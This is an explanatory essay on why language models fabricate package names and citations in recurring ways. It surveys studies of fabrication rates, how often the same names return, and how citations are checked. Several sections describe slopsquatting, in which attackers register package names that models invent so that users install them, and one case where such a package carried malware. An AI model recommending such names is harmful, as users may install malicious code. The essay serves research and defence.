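# Why language models fabricate identifiers in systematic, predictable ways

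## What fabricated identifiers are and why their recurrence needs explaining

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text a user supplies. Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they sometimes refer to software packages, academic papers, web addresses or people that do not exist. These inventions often recur, so someone else who asks the same or a similar question may get the same nonexistent package or paper. One documented case, from 2023, is the package name "huggingface-cli".

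Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, let programmers work with its site from a terminal using the command `huggingface-cli`. The package containing that command had a different name, `huggingface_hub`, and Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide gives the installation instruction as `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. The program pip fetches Python packages, normally from PyPI, Python's official package registry. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that language models kept giving a shorter instruction, `pip install huggingface-cli`, even though PyPI had no package of that name.

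So Lanyado made an empty one and uploaded it in December 2023, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). By February 2024, the installation notes for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, listed his package instead of the real tool. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He had also uploaded a second package under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. We can't tell from the count how many installs began with a model's answer, because some people may have copied the command from pages like Alibaba's and others may have guessed that the package shared the command's name.

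A malicious package in the same place could have done real damage. This attack is now called slopsquatting, which means registering a package under a name that models invent. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the term in April 2025 while discussing registries' logs of failed requests with the blogger who wrote *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Those logs reveal the nonexistent packages that people try to install. The term plays on typosquatting, the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular package and waiting for someone to mistype the name. Slopsquatting relies on models repeating the names they invent, because an attacker would have nothing worth registering if models came up with a new name every time.

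### Why identifiers are good material

Researchers use "hallucination" for output that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no basis. Much of this output is hard to score because careful readers can disagree about whether a summary distorts a novel's plot or a medical answer overstates a risk. An identifier is a string meant to pick out one existing thing. Package names, citations, DOIs (permanent codes for publications), web addresses and personal names are all identifiers. A model fabricates an identifier when it presents one as real although nothing with that name or combination of details exists. These fabrications are usually easier to score because readers can check whether the identifier refers to a real thing.

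Another advantage of identifiers, and the more important one here, is that a program can count repeated mistakes by checking whether two wrong package names match. With summaries of a novel, it's unclear what would count as the same mistake happening twice, because two wrong summaries are never quite the same.

The existence check needs care because the result can depend on the registry and the date, as "huggingface-cli" shows. Homebrew's *brew install huggingface-cli* page lists it as an installable program for macOS and Linux, and Homebrew users who type the name get the real tool. PyPI's *HuggingFace integration* page shows version 0.1 of a package with no description, so a researcher who looked the name up in 2024 would have found a package where Lanyado had earlier found none. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) later announced a replacement for the real command, called `hf`.

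Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) judges each name as of the moment the model produced it, so a package registered later does not make the earlier answer correct. Churilov also had to drop 26 names from an earlier list because the models had used them correctly in import statements, where Python expects the module's name rather than the package's. The opposite error is to trust any name that resolves, since it may not be the one the user needed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. A classifier flagged 179 of their package recommendations as hallucinated, but about half of those names exist on PyPI. One was `skimage`, which programmers type to import the scikit-image library but which is not the name of that library's package.

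### How a model arrives at a name

Unless it has a search tool, a model does not look packages up. It writes a name the way it writes everything else, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word ("huggingface-cli" might split into four or five). At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

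This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Software samples from it, meaning that it draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, then adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

*T* is the temperature, which is set by whoever runs the model. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 2, the higher-scoring token is about 7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, about 55 times as likely at 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at 2. The same token leads at any temperature, and close to zero, sampling amounts to taking the top token at every step.

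In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to name "skills", small bundles of instructions that AI agents download from public registries. For one real skill, which dealt with common errors in a certain product, a model gave names of the form [product]-troubleshooting and [product]-debug, but never the registered name. Changing the temperature mostly changed which paraphrase it gave.

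The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a name has four tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, the model generates the name about 81% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.5, it generates the name about 6% of the time. A name therefore recurs often only if every token in it is highly probable.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. This objective rewards matching the text and contains no separate check on whether a name exists. In ordinary text, a package name nearly always follows `pip install` and an admission of ignorance almost never does, so a model that has begun to write the command will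 almost always finish it with some name. Later training, on example conversations and on ratings of the model's answers, can teach the model to abstain, which means declining to give an answer or a name it does not know.

The model turns the input into final scores by computing intermediate numbers for each token, called internal activations. Researchers can read and alter these activations, which gives them evidence that the output alone can't provide about why the model produced a particular name.

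### What chance would predict

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, introduce hallucinations as a by-product of generating text probabilistically, subject to random sampling errors. As a description of how a model picks a single token this is fair enough, but it does not by itself lead anyone to expect the same error twice. Suppose that a model drew its answer to some question evenly from 1,000 plausible package names. The chance of seeing the first name again at least once in nine further runs would be

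1 − (999/1000)⁹ ≈ 0.9%

and the chance of seeing it in all nine would be one in 10²⁷. When Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts ten times each, 43% of the fabricated names came back in every run and 39% in none, in the figures that Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* quotes from the full study.

The calculation also works backwards. If a name has probability *p* on each run, it appears in ten runs out of ten with probability *p*¹⁰, and for that to reach even one half, *p* has to be about 0.93. So the names that always return are not members of a large, evenly weighted crowd. For the prompts in question, the model has put most of its probability on them. Sampling is still random, but the die is heavily loaded, and it is the loading that needs an explanation. (For the names that never came back, the plain-chance picture may be roughly right.)

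At a temperature near zero, a model given the same prompt repeats almost anything it says, true or false. Rerunning the prompt at that setting therefore shows which name is most probable, but not how much more probable it is than the alternatives.

### Recurrence and copying

The same fabricated identifier can recur across repeated runs, different prompts or different models, and these cases don't all have the same explanation. When a model repeats a name under an identical prompt, the cause could be a quirk of the wording. If the name also returns under differently worded prompts, it is more likely tied to the topic or the task. Recurrence across models from different companies suggests a cause that the models share. Lanyado found 215 fabricated package names that all four of the models he tested produced, and Churilov found 104 that all five of his did. Churilov suggests two sources for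 such names: public tutorials and posts that refer to a package by an informal name or a module name, and naming conventions that models extend too far. For the two models whose fabricated names overlapped most, he could not tell whether the overlap came from shared training text or from convergent naming habits.

Plain copying could produce every one of these patterns. If a popular tutorial once printed a wrong install command and several companies trained on it, their models might all repeat the command without inventing anything. Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, suspected that old training data was the cause. The training text of GPT-3.5, the model he tested, ended in September 2021, so it might have recommended packages that had since disappeared. Spracklen and colleagues found that deleted packages were a "negligible source" of the names, as Help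 Net Security reports, but the models could still be copying human mistakes.

It is unclear whether the model came up with `pip install huggingface-cli` itself or learned it from a person's mistake. Hugging Face already used "huggingface-cli" as a command, so the model only had to put that string after `pip install`. Neither Lanyado nor The Register traces the command back far enough to show whether a person had already made the same mistake in writing. The question is even harder to answer for later models, because they could have learned the error from Alibaba's installation notes.

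Names move from one set into another in other cases too. Yuan and colleagues collected 5,669 distinct fabricated skill names, and 851 exactly matched an existing package on PyPI or npm, the registry for JavaScript. Some of those matches are probably coincidence, because the two registries hold about five million names and a short descriptive phrase has a fair chance of matching one. The remaining 85% match no package in either registry, so borrowing whole package names can't be the general explanation.

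To tell whether a model copied an identifier or invented it, a researcher would have to search the model's training text for the same string in the same role, such as after an install command. Finding it would make copying the likely explanation. A thorough search that found nothing would favour invention, but few companies publish their training text.

### Two questions, two accounts

An explanation has to cover both why the model gives an identifier when it could abstain and why it gives that particular one. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence about one may not help answer the other.

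Permission to abstain is evidently not enough to stop models from fabricating identifiers. For his 2024 tests, Lanyado used LangChain, a software framework whose default prompt told the models to say so if they did not know the answer. All four still gave fabricated packages, at rates between 22.2% and 64.5%. GPT-3.5 had the lowest rate. In his earlier study, without that prompt, it had fabricated at least one package for almost 30% of the questions. The instruction may have helped a little, but the questions and programming languages had changed too. Even a model that abstains often may not reliably do so when it should. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code recommended nothing for 90.9% of prompts, yet 34.6% of the distinct names it did give were fabricated.

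The two accounts that bear most directly on these questions come from the psychology of memory and from research on models' internal activations.

In psychologists' word-list studies, an associative lure is a word that people falsely remember seeing because it is associated with many of the words on the list. By analogy, a model would write `pip install huggingface-cli` because the company, the command and the install instruction occur together so often in its training text that their combination scores higher than the correct but odder-looking name.

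Entity recognition is a model's internal signal of whether it can recall facts about a named thing. Researchers have found features, which are directions in a model's activations, that behave like such a signal. On this account, the familiar name "Hugging Face" triggers the signal for a known thing, which keeps the model from abstaining, so it answers even though it cannot recall the package's actual name.

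## Measuring how often invented package names recur

Both accounts have to explain why fabricated names recur, but the measured rate of recurrence depends a good deal on how researchers count. One widely quoted count, of 127 package names that five leading models had all supposedly invented, included names that the models had used correctly.

Researchers choose a set of prompts and have a model write code for each. They extract the package names from the answers and check every name against the registry as it stood when the model produced it. To measure recurrence, they run the same prompts again and compare the names that different models give.

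The baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% did not exist. The average share of invented packages was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names, so each name appeared about twice on average.

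### Choosing prompts and generating code

Spracklen and colleagues took half of their prompts from the most upvoted questions under 240 topic tags on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, they had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, turn the description of each of the 5,000 most downloaded packages per language into a coding task. At least one real package fits each of these tasks, so a lack of real options can't explain a fabricated answer.

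The choice of prompts affects the rate. In 2024, the Stack Overflow questions produced a higher rate than the package-based tasks in 29 of the 30 model-language pairs. When Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, the package-based tasks produced the higher rate for all five. It is hard to say why the order flipped, since Churilov also extracted the names differently. He notes that the newer models may have trained on the prompts, which had been public since January 2025. That would lower his rates.

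Temperature also affects how often models invent package names, at least for some languages. Spracklen and colleagues found that rates rose with temperature, slowly up to 1 and steeply beyond it for the OpenAI models. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found no clear effect in Rust, whose packages are called "crates". Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the problem. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, had eight small open models always take the most probable token, and the average rate fell only from 29.7% to 25.6%. For many prompts, a model therefore invents a name even when it takes the most probable token at every step.

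### Extracting the names

Code seldom states which packages it needs, because import statements give module names instead. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements when collecting package names. They searched the answers for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and sent the original prompt again, this time asking which packages would help.

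Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so most of the names came from the two follow-up questions. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, 1,381 of 76,313 names came from install commands. Under the instructions for the last question, the model had to reply with a list of packages and begin with a package name, so it could not abstain, even though some of the Stack Overflow questions needed no package. The 2024 rates may therefore be higher than they would be for models that could answer "none".

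Other researchers took package names from the code itself. Churilov used install commands and import statements, and Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, used import statements. This method records what models write without asking them a follow-up question, but any module whose name differs from its package's name can be mistaken for a fabrication.

### Checking each name

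Spracklen and colleagues compared the names with lists of everything on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024. Churilov's first three versions reused lists that were older than his test, so they missed packages that had appeared in between. For version 4, in November 2026, he queried the live registries, using two independent methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if all four checks agreed. For each package that existed, he compared its creation date with when the model had named it. Of the 2,464 names that reached this stage, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them.

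*Importing Phantoms* uses an earlier cutoff, the end of the model's training data, and counts any package registered later as fabricated. The two rules give different results for a package registered after training but before the test. A user could install it, but the model can't have learned its name from training text. Churilov's rule suits studying what happens to users, while the earlier cutoff makes more sense for tracing where a name came from.

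Registries also leave out modules that come with the language. A check against PyPI alone would label Python's built-in `os` and `math` as fabrications. Djire and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations made this mistake. In their own tests, it would have raised the Python fabrication rate from 24.7% to 32.3% under ordinary sampling, and by as much as 9.4 percentage points under one of the defences they tested. Churilov looked for standard-library modules among his candidate names and found none, so the size of the error probably depends on the models and on how researchers ask for names.

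### False alarms that recur

An error in extraction or checking tends to repeat identically, so it can inflate recurrence more than the rate. When several models correctly import a real module, they all write the same module name, which a naive check counts as a name they all invented. In Churilov's Python data, such import names made up 54 of 2,299 candidates (about 2%), but 26 of the 121 candidates common to all five models (about 21%).

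Removing them is the main reason Churilov now reports 104 shared names. The old figure of 127 also didn't match his stored data, which gave 139. The rates also fell by about a fifth for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated mentions dropped from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions he removed, 189 were import names, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept.

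A few false alarms may remain because Churilov's list of import names covers only about 1,157 common Python modules. Four of the 104 shared names begin with `@ember/`, the prefix for modules that the Ember JavaScript framework ships inside its main package. Only the Ember organisation can register names with that prefix.

The same thing happened in Rust on a larger scale. Zheng and colleagues found that 45.47% of the crate names they flagged were real modules that the code had treated as separate crates. These are programming errors, but the models did not invent the names. Of the distinct misplaced modules, 55% came from at least two models, compared with 25% of the other names. Several of the ten most frequent names in the study also look like standard Rust types with a stray character in front, which suggests that the parser misread some of the code.

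### Counting mentions or generations

Churilov reports two rates. A mention is one appearance of a package name, and a generation is one complete answer to one prompt:

rate per mention = fabricated mentions / all package mentions

rate per generation = generations with at least one fabricated name / all generations

Suppose a model answers ten prompts. Nine answers name the same real package and nothing else, and the tenth names four other real packages and six fabricated ones. The model fabricated 6 of 19 mentions (32%), but only 1 answer in 10 contains a fabrication (10%). Djire and colleagues also average the fabricated share within each answer, which here gives 6%. Yuan and colleagues count each distinct name once, which gives 6 fabricated names out of 11 (55%).

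Models can rank differently depending on whether fabrications are measured per package mention or per generation. Among the five models Churilov tested, the rate per mention ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). Per generation, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, at 2.15%, because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. Such responses add no package mentions but still count as generations. The rate per mention better indicates how far a user can trust a name the model gives. The rate per generation is closer to how often users will encounter a fabrication, but it favors models that often decline or return no usable code.

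| Study | Systems tested | Source of the names | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16 models, Python and JavaScript | Install commands and follow-up questions | 3.59–35.71% of mentions |
| *Importing Phantoms* | 11 models, three languages | Import statements | 0.22–46.15%, measured per prompt |
| Churilov | 5 models, Python and JavaScript | Install commands and import statements | 3.63–5.02% of mentions |
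| Djire and colleagues | 8 small open models, four languages | Lists of recommended packages | 16.1–47.9% of mentions |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 models in the main test, Rust | Crate references in code | 16.18–26.90% of mentions |
| Yuan and colleagues | 12 models and agents, skill names | Lists of recommended skills | 6.5–62.0% of distinct names |

Two rates can be hard to compare even when both are measured per mention. Churilov describes the best 2026 model as practically equal to the best from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at 3.59%, but that figure covers only Python. Adding JavaScript raises GPT-4 Turbo's rate to 3.76%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.38% against 3.59%) and better in JavaScript (2.04% against 4.00%). Because the extraction methods differed, gaps of this size are weak evidence of progress or decline.

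The gap in fabrication rates between open and commercial models has closed among the leading models. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, fabricated 4.80% of its package mentions. The rates from Djire and colleagues show that the gap persists for the small open models people run on their own machines.

### Running the same prompt again

To test repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already led a model to fabricate a package. They ran each prompt ten more times and counted how often the original name returned. The test covered four models and only Python. As the figures quoted earlier show, 43% of the names returned in all ten runs and 39% never did. The full study adds that 58% returned more than once, so about 15% came back between two and nine times and about 3% exactly once. (The researchers' own later summary rounds the results to 45% for every run and 60% for at least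 one.)

Choosing prompts that had already produced a fabrication favours persistent names, because a name that a model gives often is more likely to appear in the first run. Suppose a model answers one prompt with the same wrong name on 99% of runs, and answers another with any of 99 wrong names, each on 1% of runs. A single run of both prompts will usually produce one wrong name from each. Over ten reruns, the first name has about a 90% chance of returning every time, and the second has about a 90% chance of never returning. The results would show two equal peaks, at ten repeats and at zero, although only one in a hundred of the model's wrong names is persistent.

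This selection suits a study of slopsquatting, since an attacker also starts from a name that has already appeared once. We can't use it to estimate how often an ordinary prompt leads to a recurring fabrication.

Temperature may also explain some of the 43%. In their main tests of open models, Spracklen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for writing code but 0.01 for the follow-up questions about packages. If the repeat test kept those settings, repeating the original prompt would have produced nearly the same list each time, and only names based on newly written code could have varied much.

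Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on skill names in 2026, with 500 randomly chosen prompts, seven systems and ten runs each. For each prompt that produced fabrications, they counted the runs that contained the most frequent fabricated name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name in 7.8 of ten runs on average, and in all ten runs in 53% of cases. Strong persistence evidently isn't common to all language models, since the open models gave their most frequent name in only 1.5 to 2.0 runs. The minimum possible is 1, because a name must appear at least once to be counted.

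In the same test, 50 names covered 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's fabricated recommendations. This may overstate how few names an attacker would need, because one prompt could contribute up to ten recommendations of the same name, and other questions might produce other names. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so his data can show recurrence across prompts and models but not across repeated runs.

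### Comparing models

Churilov measures the overlap between two models with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of names that both models fabricated by the number that at least one of them did:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini fabricated 1,005 distinct names between them, and 344 came from both, so *J* = 344/1,005 = 0.342. No other pair overlapped as much, and the mean over all ten pairs was 0.219. Models therefore don't share most of the names they fabricate. Spracklen and colleagues found the same in 2024. In their study, 81% of distinct names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families.

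The 104 names common to all five models are a small minority, but they are unusually close to real ones. A single edit (adding, deleting or replacing one character) turns 54 of them into the name of a registered package. Churilov had earlier allowed two edits, but the registries are so crowded that 81 of the 104 fall within two edits of a real name. Only 13.4% of all the fabricated Python names from 2024 were that close. Those names were compared with a smaller registry and came from many weaker models, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

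Whether 104 is a surprising number depends on what chance would produce. The DeepSeek and GPT sets contain 1,005 + 344 = 1,349 names in total, or about 675 each. If each of the five models had drawn 675 names independently and evenly from the 2,282 that Churilov found across all of them, the expected number common to all five would be

2,282 × (675/2,282)⁵ ≈ 5

The observed number is about 20 times as high as independent, even draws would produce, but such draws are a weak comparison because all five models answered the same prompts. If a prompt asks about a particular file format, a plausible package name will usually mention that format. Two models could therefore arrive at the same wrong name because few plausible names fit the question.

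A name that suits hundreds of prompts also has hundreds of chances to enter each model's set, while a name for one obscure task may have only one. If 175 of the 2,282 names each had a 90% chance of entering any given model's set, and the rest filled the remaining places evenly, five models drawing independently would have about 105 names in common. Churilov observed 104. This overlap is good evidence that some fabrications are highly probable for every model, but it doesn't show that the models learned them from the same text. A fairer test would hold the prompt fixed and compare the models' agreement on one wrong name with the number of other wrong names that would have fitted equally well.

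### Names that people later registered

Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed public until November. He used the accident to test whether publishing fabricated names leads people to register them. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One was among the 104 shared names, and the other 24 were among the 2,178 that had never been public.

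For the main comparison, Churilov matched the shared names with names that exactly four of the five models had fabricated. People had registered none of the 87 shared names and 2 of the 101 comparison names. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points in the registration rate due to publication, but the groups were too small to detect a modest effect.

At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware, which npm later removed. Such cases are rare, but they matter for training methods that use a registry to decide which names a model should unlearn.

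## Checking invented citations and web addresses

One query to the registry usually shows whether a package name exists. A citation is harder to check because it combines a title, authors, a journal or conference, a year and often a DOI. A model can take each part from a real paper and still produce a combination that matches no actual paper.

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis. The model gave a 2010 article that doesn't exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. The journal it named is real, and Chitturi and Raghunathan are real co-authors, although the model got their initials wrong. "RFM and CLV" opens the title of a 2005 paper by three other people.

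### Comparing the fields

A checker normally looks up the DOI, if there is one, and searches for the title in indexes such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar. The next step is to compare the other fields with the closest record. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, turned this comparison into a score:

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

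Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames and *v* the similarity of the venues, all between 0 and 1. The year term *y* is 1 for the same year, 0.5 for years one apart and 0 otherwise. A citation counts as existing if it scores at least 0.85, and as a fabrication if it scores below 0.60 or the search finds no candidate. Anything in between is unresolved.

If a model gives a real paper's exact title, year and venue but invents all the authors, the citation scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 and counts as unresolved. A citation with the right authors, year and venue but a title that only half matches the real one scores 0.70 and is also unresolved. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved citations by hand, 16 were fabrications, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear.

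Moving the cut-off can change the results substantially. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used a similar score out of 100 and treated every citation below 80 as hallucinated. Of those citations, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked a sample of 75 from that band and found that 71 were real papers. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the hallucination rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower figure is probably closer to how often the model invents a paper, because the higher one also includes real papers with wrong details.

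A failed search is weak evidence too. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to flag 2,530 suspicious citations in published papers, then had 16 research assistants look for each one. About half (1,301) were valid, 490 pointed to websites or other non-academic sources, and the remaining 739 were wrong or untraceable.

Looking in the place where the cited paper should be is more convincing. For one citation, Xu and colleagues read through the full proceedings of the named conference and confirmed that the paper wasn't there. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a false reference that was caught from its page number, because no paper in the named proceedings starts on page 974.

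### Which fields go wrong

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent test of individual citation fields in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it in full, including a DOI or a PubMed number (which identifies an entry in the main biomedical index).

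Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched no paper in any of the four indexes searched. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave at least one identifier that led to it. In 12.0%, the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined.

Even when the paper was real and the identifier worked, the author list was right in only 51.7% of references, compared with 97.1% for the journal and 95.8% for the year. The model typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Checking only the title and DOI would miss this difference.

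A working identifier can also lead to the wrong paper. One model gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another paired a real immunotherapy title with an identifier for an economics paper. This may be partly because a title offers clues to the likely journal and even authors, but almost none to an arbitrary string of digits.

Fabricated titles often come with real venues. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that in Walters and Wilder's 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the fabricated citations always named real journals. There are far fewer journals than articles, and each journal's name appears in many references, so a model gets much more training on it than on an article's title.

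Other false citations reword a real title, but people do this too, so it isn't a reliable sign of a language model. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper citing "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", with the right authors and venue. The real title spells out both abbreviations and is about three times as long. The paper predates ChatGPT, so the error was most likely a person's shorthand.

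Most false references that reach print seem to have errors in more than one field. Ansari examined 100 false references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that 66 were total fabrications and all 100 had errors in several fields.

### Famous papers and recent ones

Models reproduce a citation more accurately when many other papers cite the same work. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computing topics and found 81 of the 100 on Google Scholar. Niimi then scored how closely the model's record of each of those 81 papers matched the real one. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (*r* = 0.75).

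The later and longer version, Niimi (2025), *Hallucinate or Memorize?*, fits a curve to the same data. The curve's midpoint is at about 90 citations, and the model reproduced most records with more than roughly 1,000 citations almost word for word. Niimi uses citation count as a rough measure of how often a reference appeared in the training text, a frequency nobody outside OpenAI can check directly.

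I wouldn't rely much on the exact thresholds. The upper one (1,248 citations) is the lowest count among the near-perfect records in a small sample. "Near-perfect" also overstates the accuracy, since the model's record for the GPT-3 paper lists only 7 of its 31 authors and still scores 0.998.

Models can make errors even in references to highly cited papers. The most-cited record with errors was for a review, with 19,612 citations, of generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images. Several other highly cited papers and surveys have similar titles, and Niimi suggests that the model mixed up their details. This is only one case, but it fits the associative-lure account, in which seeing a reference many times should help a model reproduce it, but seeing many similar references should make the model more likely to confuse them.

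Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and models do badly on them. Zhao, Tang and Qian gave four models 144 questions under five sets of instructions, always at a temperature of zero:

- a plain request for a paragraph with five references
- the same request, limited to a range of recent publication years
- a survey of the literature with eight references
- the plain request, with an instruction not to claim access to training documents
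- all three constraints together

With the plain request, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations existed, compared with 23.5% for GPT-4o and less than 10% for two small open models. With the limit on years, the share fell to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 1.9% for GPT-4o. At most 2.7% of the models' citations fell outside the limit, so the models could supply a suitable year even when they couldn't supply a real paper.

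Asking for a survey raised Claude Sonnet's rate of real citations to 47.5%, the highest in the study, perhaps because surveys call for well-known work. The instruction about training documents made little difference. Combining all three left the other models with almost no real citations.

Xu and colleagues found that when 13 models listed references in 40 areas of computing, 27.6% of the citations dated 2000 were false, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The rise is partly due to papers published after a model's training ended.

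| Study | Models | Request | Test for a fabrication | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | The missing reference in a biomedical passage | Title in none of four indexes | 10.2–98.4% of responses |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 10 to 30 references in an area of computing | No sufficiently similar title | 14.2–94.9% of citations |
| Naser | 10 | References on topics in four disciplines | Score below 80 (or below 65) | 11.4–56.8% (9.3–23.8%) of citations |
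| Zhao, Tang and Qian | 4 | Five or eight references for a question | Score below 0.60 | 15.7–54.7% of citations |

The newest models do better, but their references still need checking. For the five models in the biomedical test that were released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and 31.8% were right in every field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate (10.2%), partly because it declined 52.1% of the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabrications.

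### Whether the same false citation returns

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first studies of repeated questioning, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had models generate references, then asked the models several times, in separate sessions, who wrote each one. They used a further query to estimate how much the answers overlapped. The models tended to name the same authors for real references and different authors for invented ones.

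The researchers supplied the title in every session, so the study doesn't show whether the model would have produced that title again. It does show that an invented title doesn't determine one set of authors. Another 2023 report, by Alkaissi and McFarlane, gives more direct evidence, though it is very small. According to Rao and colleagues, ChatGPT gave five references with nonexistent titles, and when asked again it returned the same titles with new years and new PubMed numbers, which again led to unrelated papers.

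Xu and colleagues measured this on a larger scale. They repeated each request between 4 and 12 times and calculated

stability = 1 − (number of distinct titles / total number of citations)

If a model gave the same list four times, its stability would be 0.75, and with 12 identical lists it would be 0.92. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 0.58 for real titles and 0.23 for false ones. GPT-5 averaged 0.51 and 0.04, so 100 false citations contained about 96 different titles. Every model repeated real titles more than false ones. A title with one word changed counted as new, so similar invented titles may recur more often than these figures suggest.

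Naser also found that a repeated title is much more likely to be real than one that appears once. Titles that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it gave in at least two. Among titles that three or more models gave, 95.6% matched, so some false titles evidently do recur.

This looks quite different from packages, where many of the fabricated names that Spracklen and colleagues retested came back in every run. One likely reason is that titles and references are longer. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a short package name will usually recur, but a 15-token title will recur only 46% of the time and a 60-token reference less than 5%.

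The questions also differed. The package retest used only prompts that had already produced a fabrication, whereas Xu and colleagues asked for references in fields as broad as robotics, where thousands of answers would fit. A fairer comparison would take narrow questions that had produced a false citation, rerun each one ten times, and count repeats of the title, the authors and the DOI separately. I expect the title would recur much more often than the whole reference, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

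### Repetition in print

As with package names, a false reference can recur in print because models generated it more than once, or because a person or a model copied it.

The largest audit can't separate these cases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. The researchers measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find, then subtracted the equivalent share for the period before ChatGPT's release. In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend held until December, the four collections together would have gained 146,932 false references in 2025.

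Subtracting the earlier rate is a sensible way to account for obscure books and bad formatting, which predate language models. But the researchers also accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited it, so a fabricated reference that had spread widely could pass as real. In a separate count, they found a steep rise since 2024 in Google Scholar entries that other papers cite but that match no real publication. Copying and repeated generation would both produce such entries.

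In the audit's arXiv data, authors named in the excess references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. Models seem to draw on prominent names in a field, which makes it more plausible that two models would credit the same person with different nonexistent papers.

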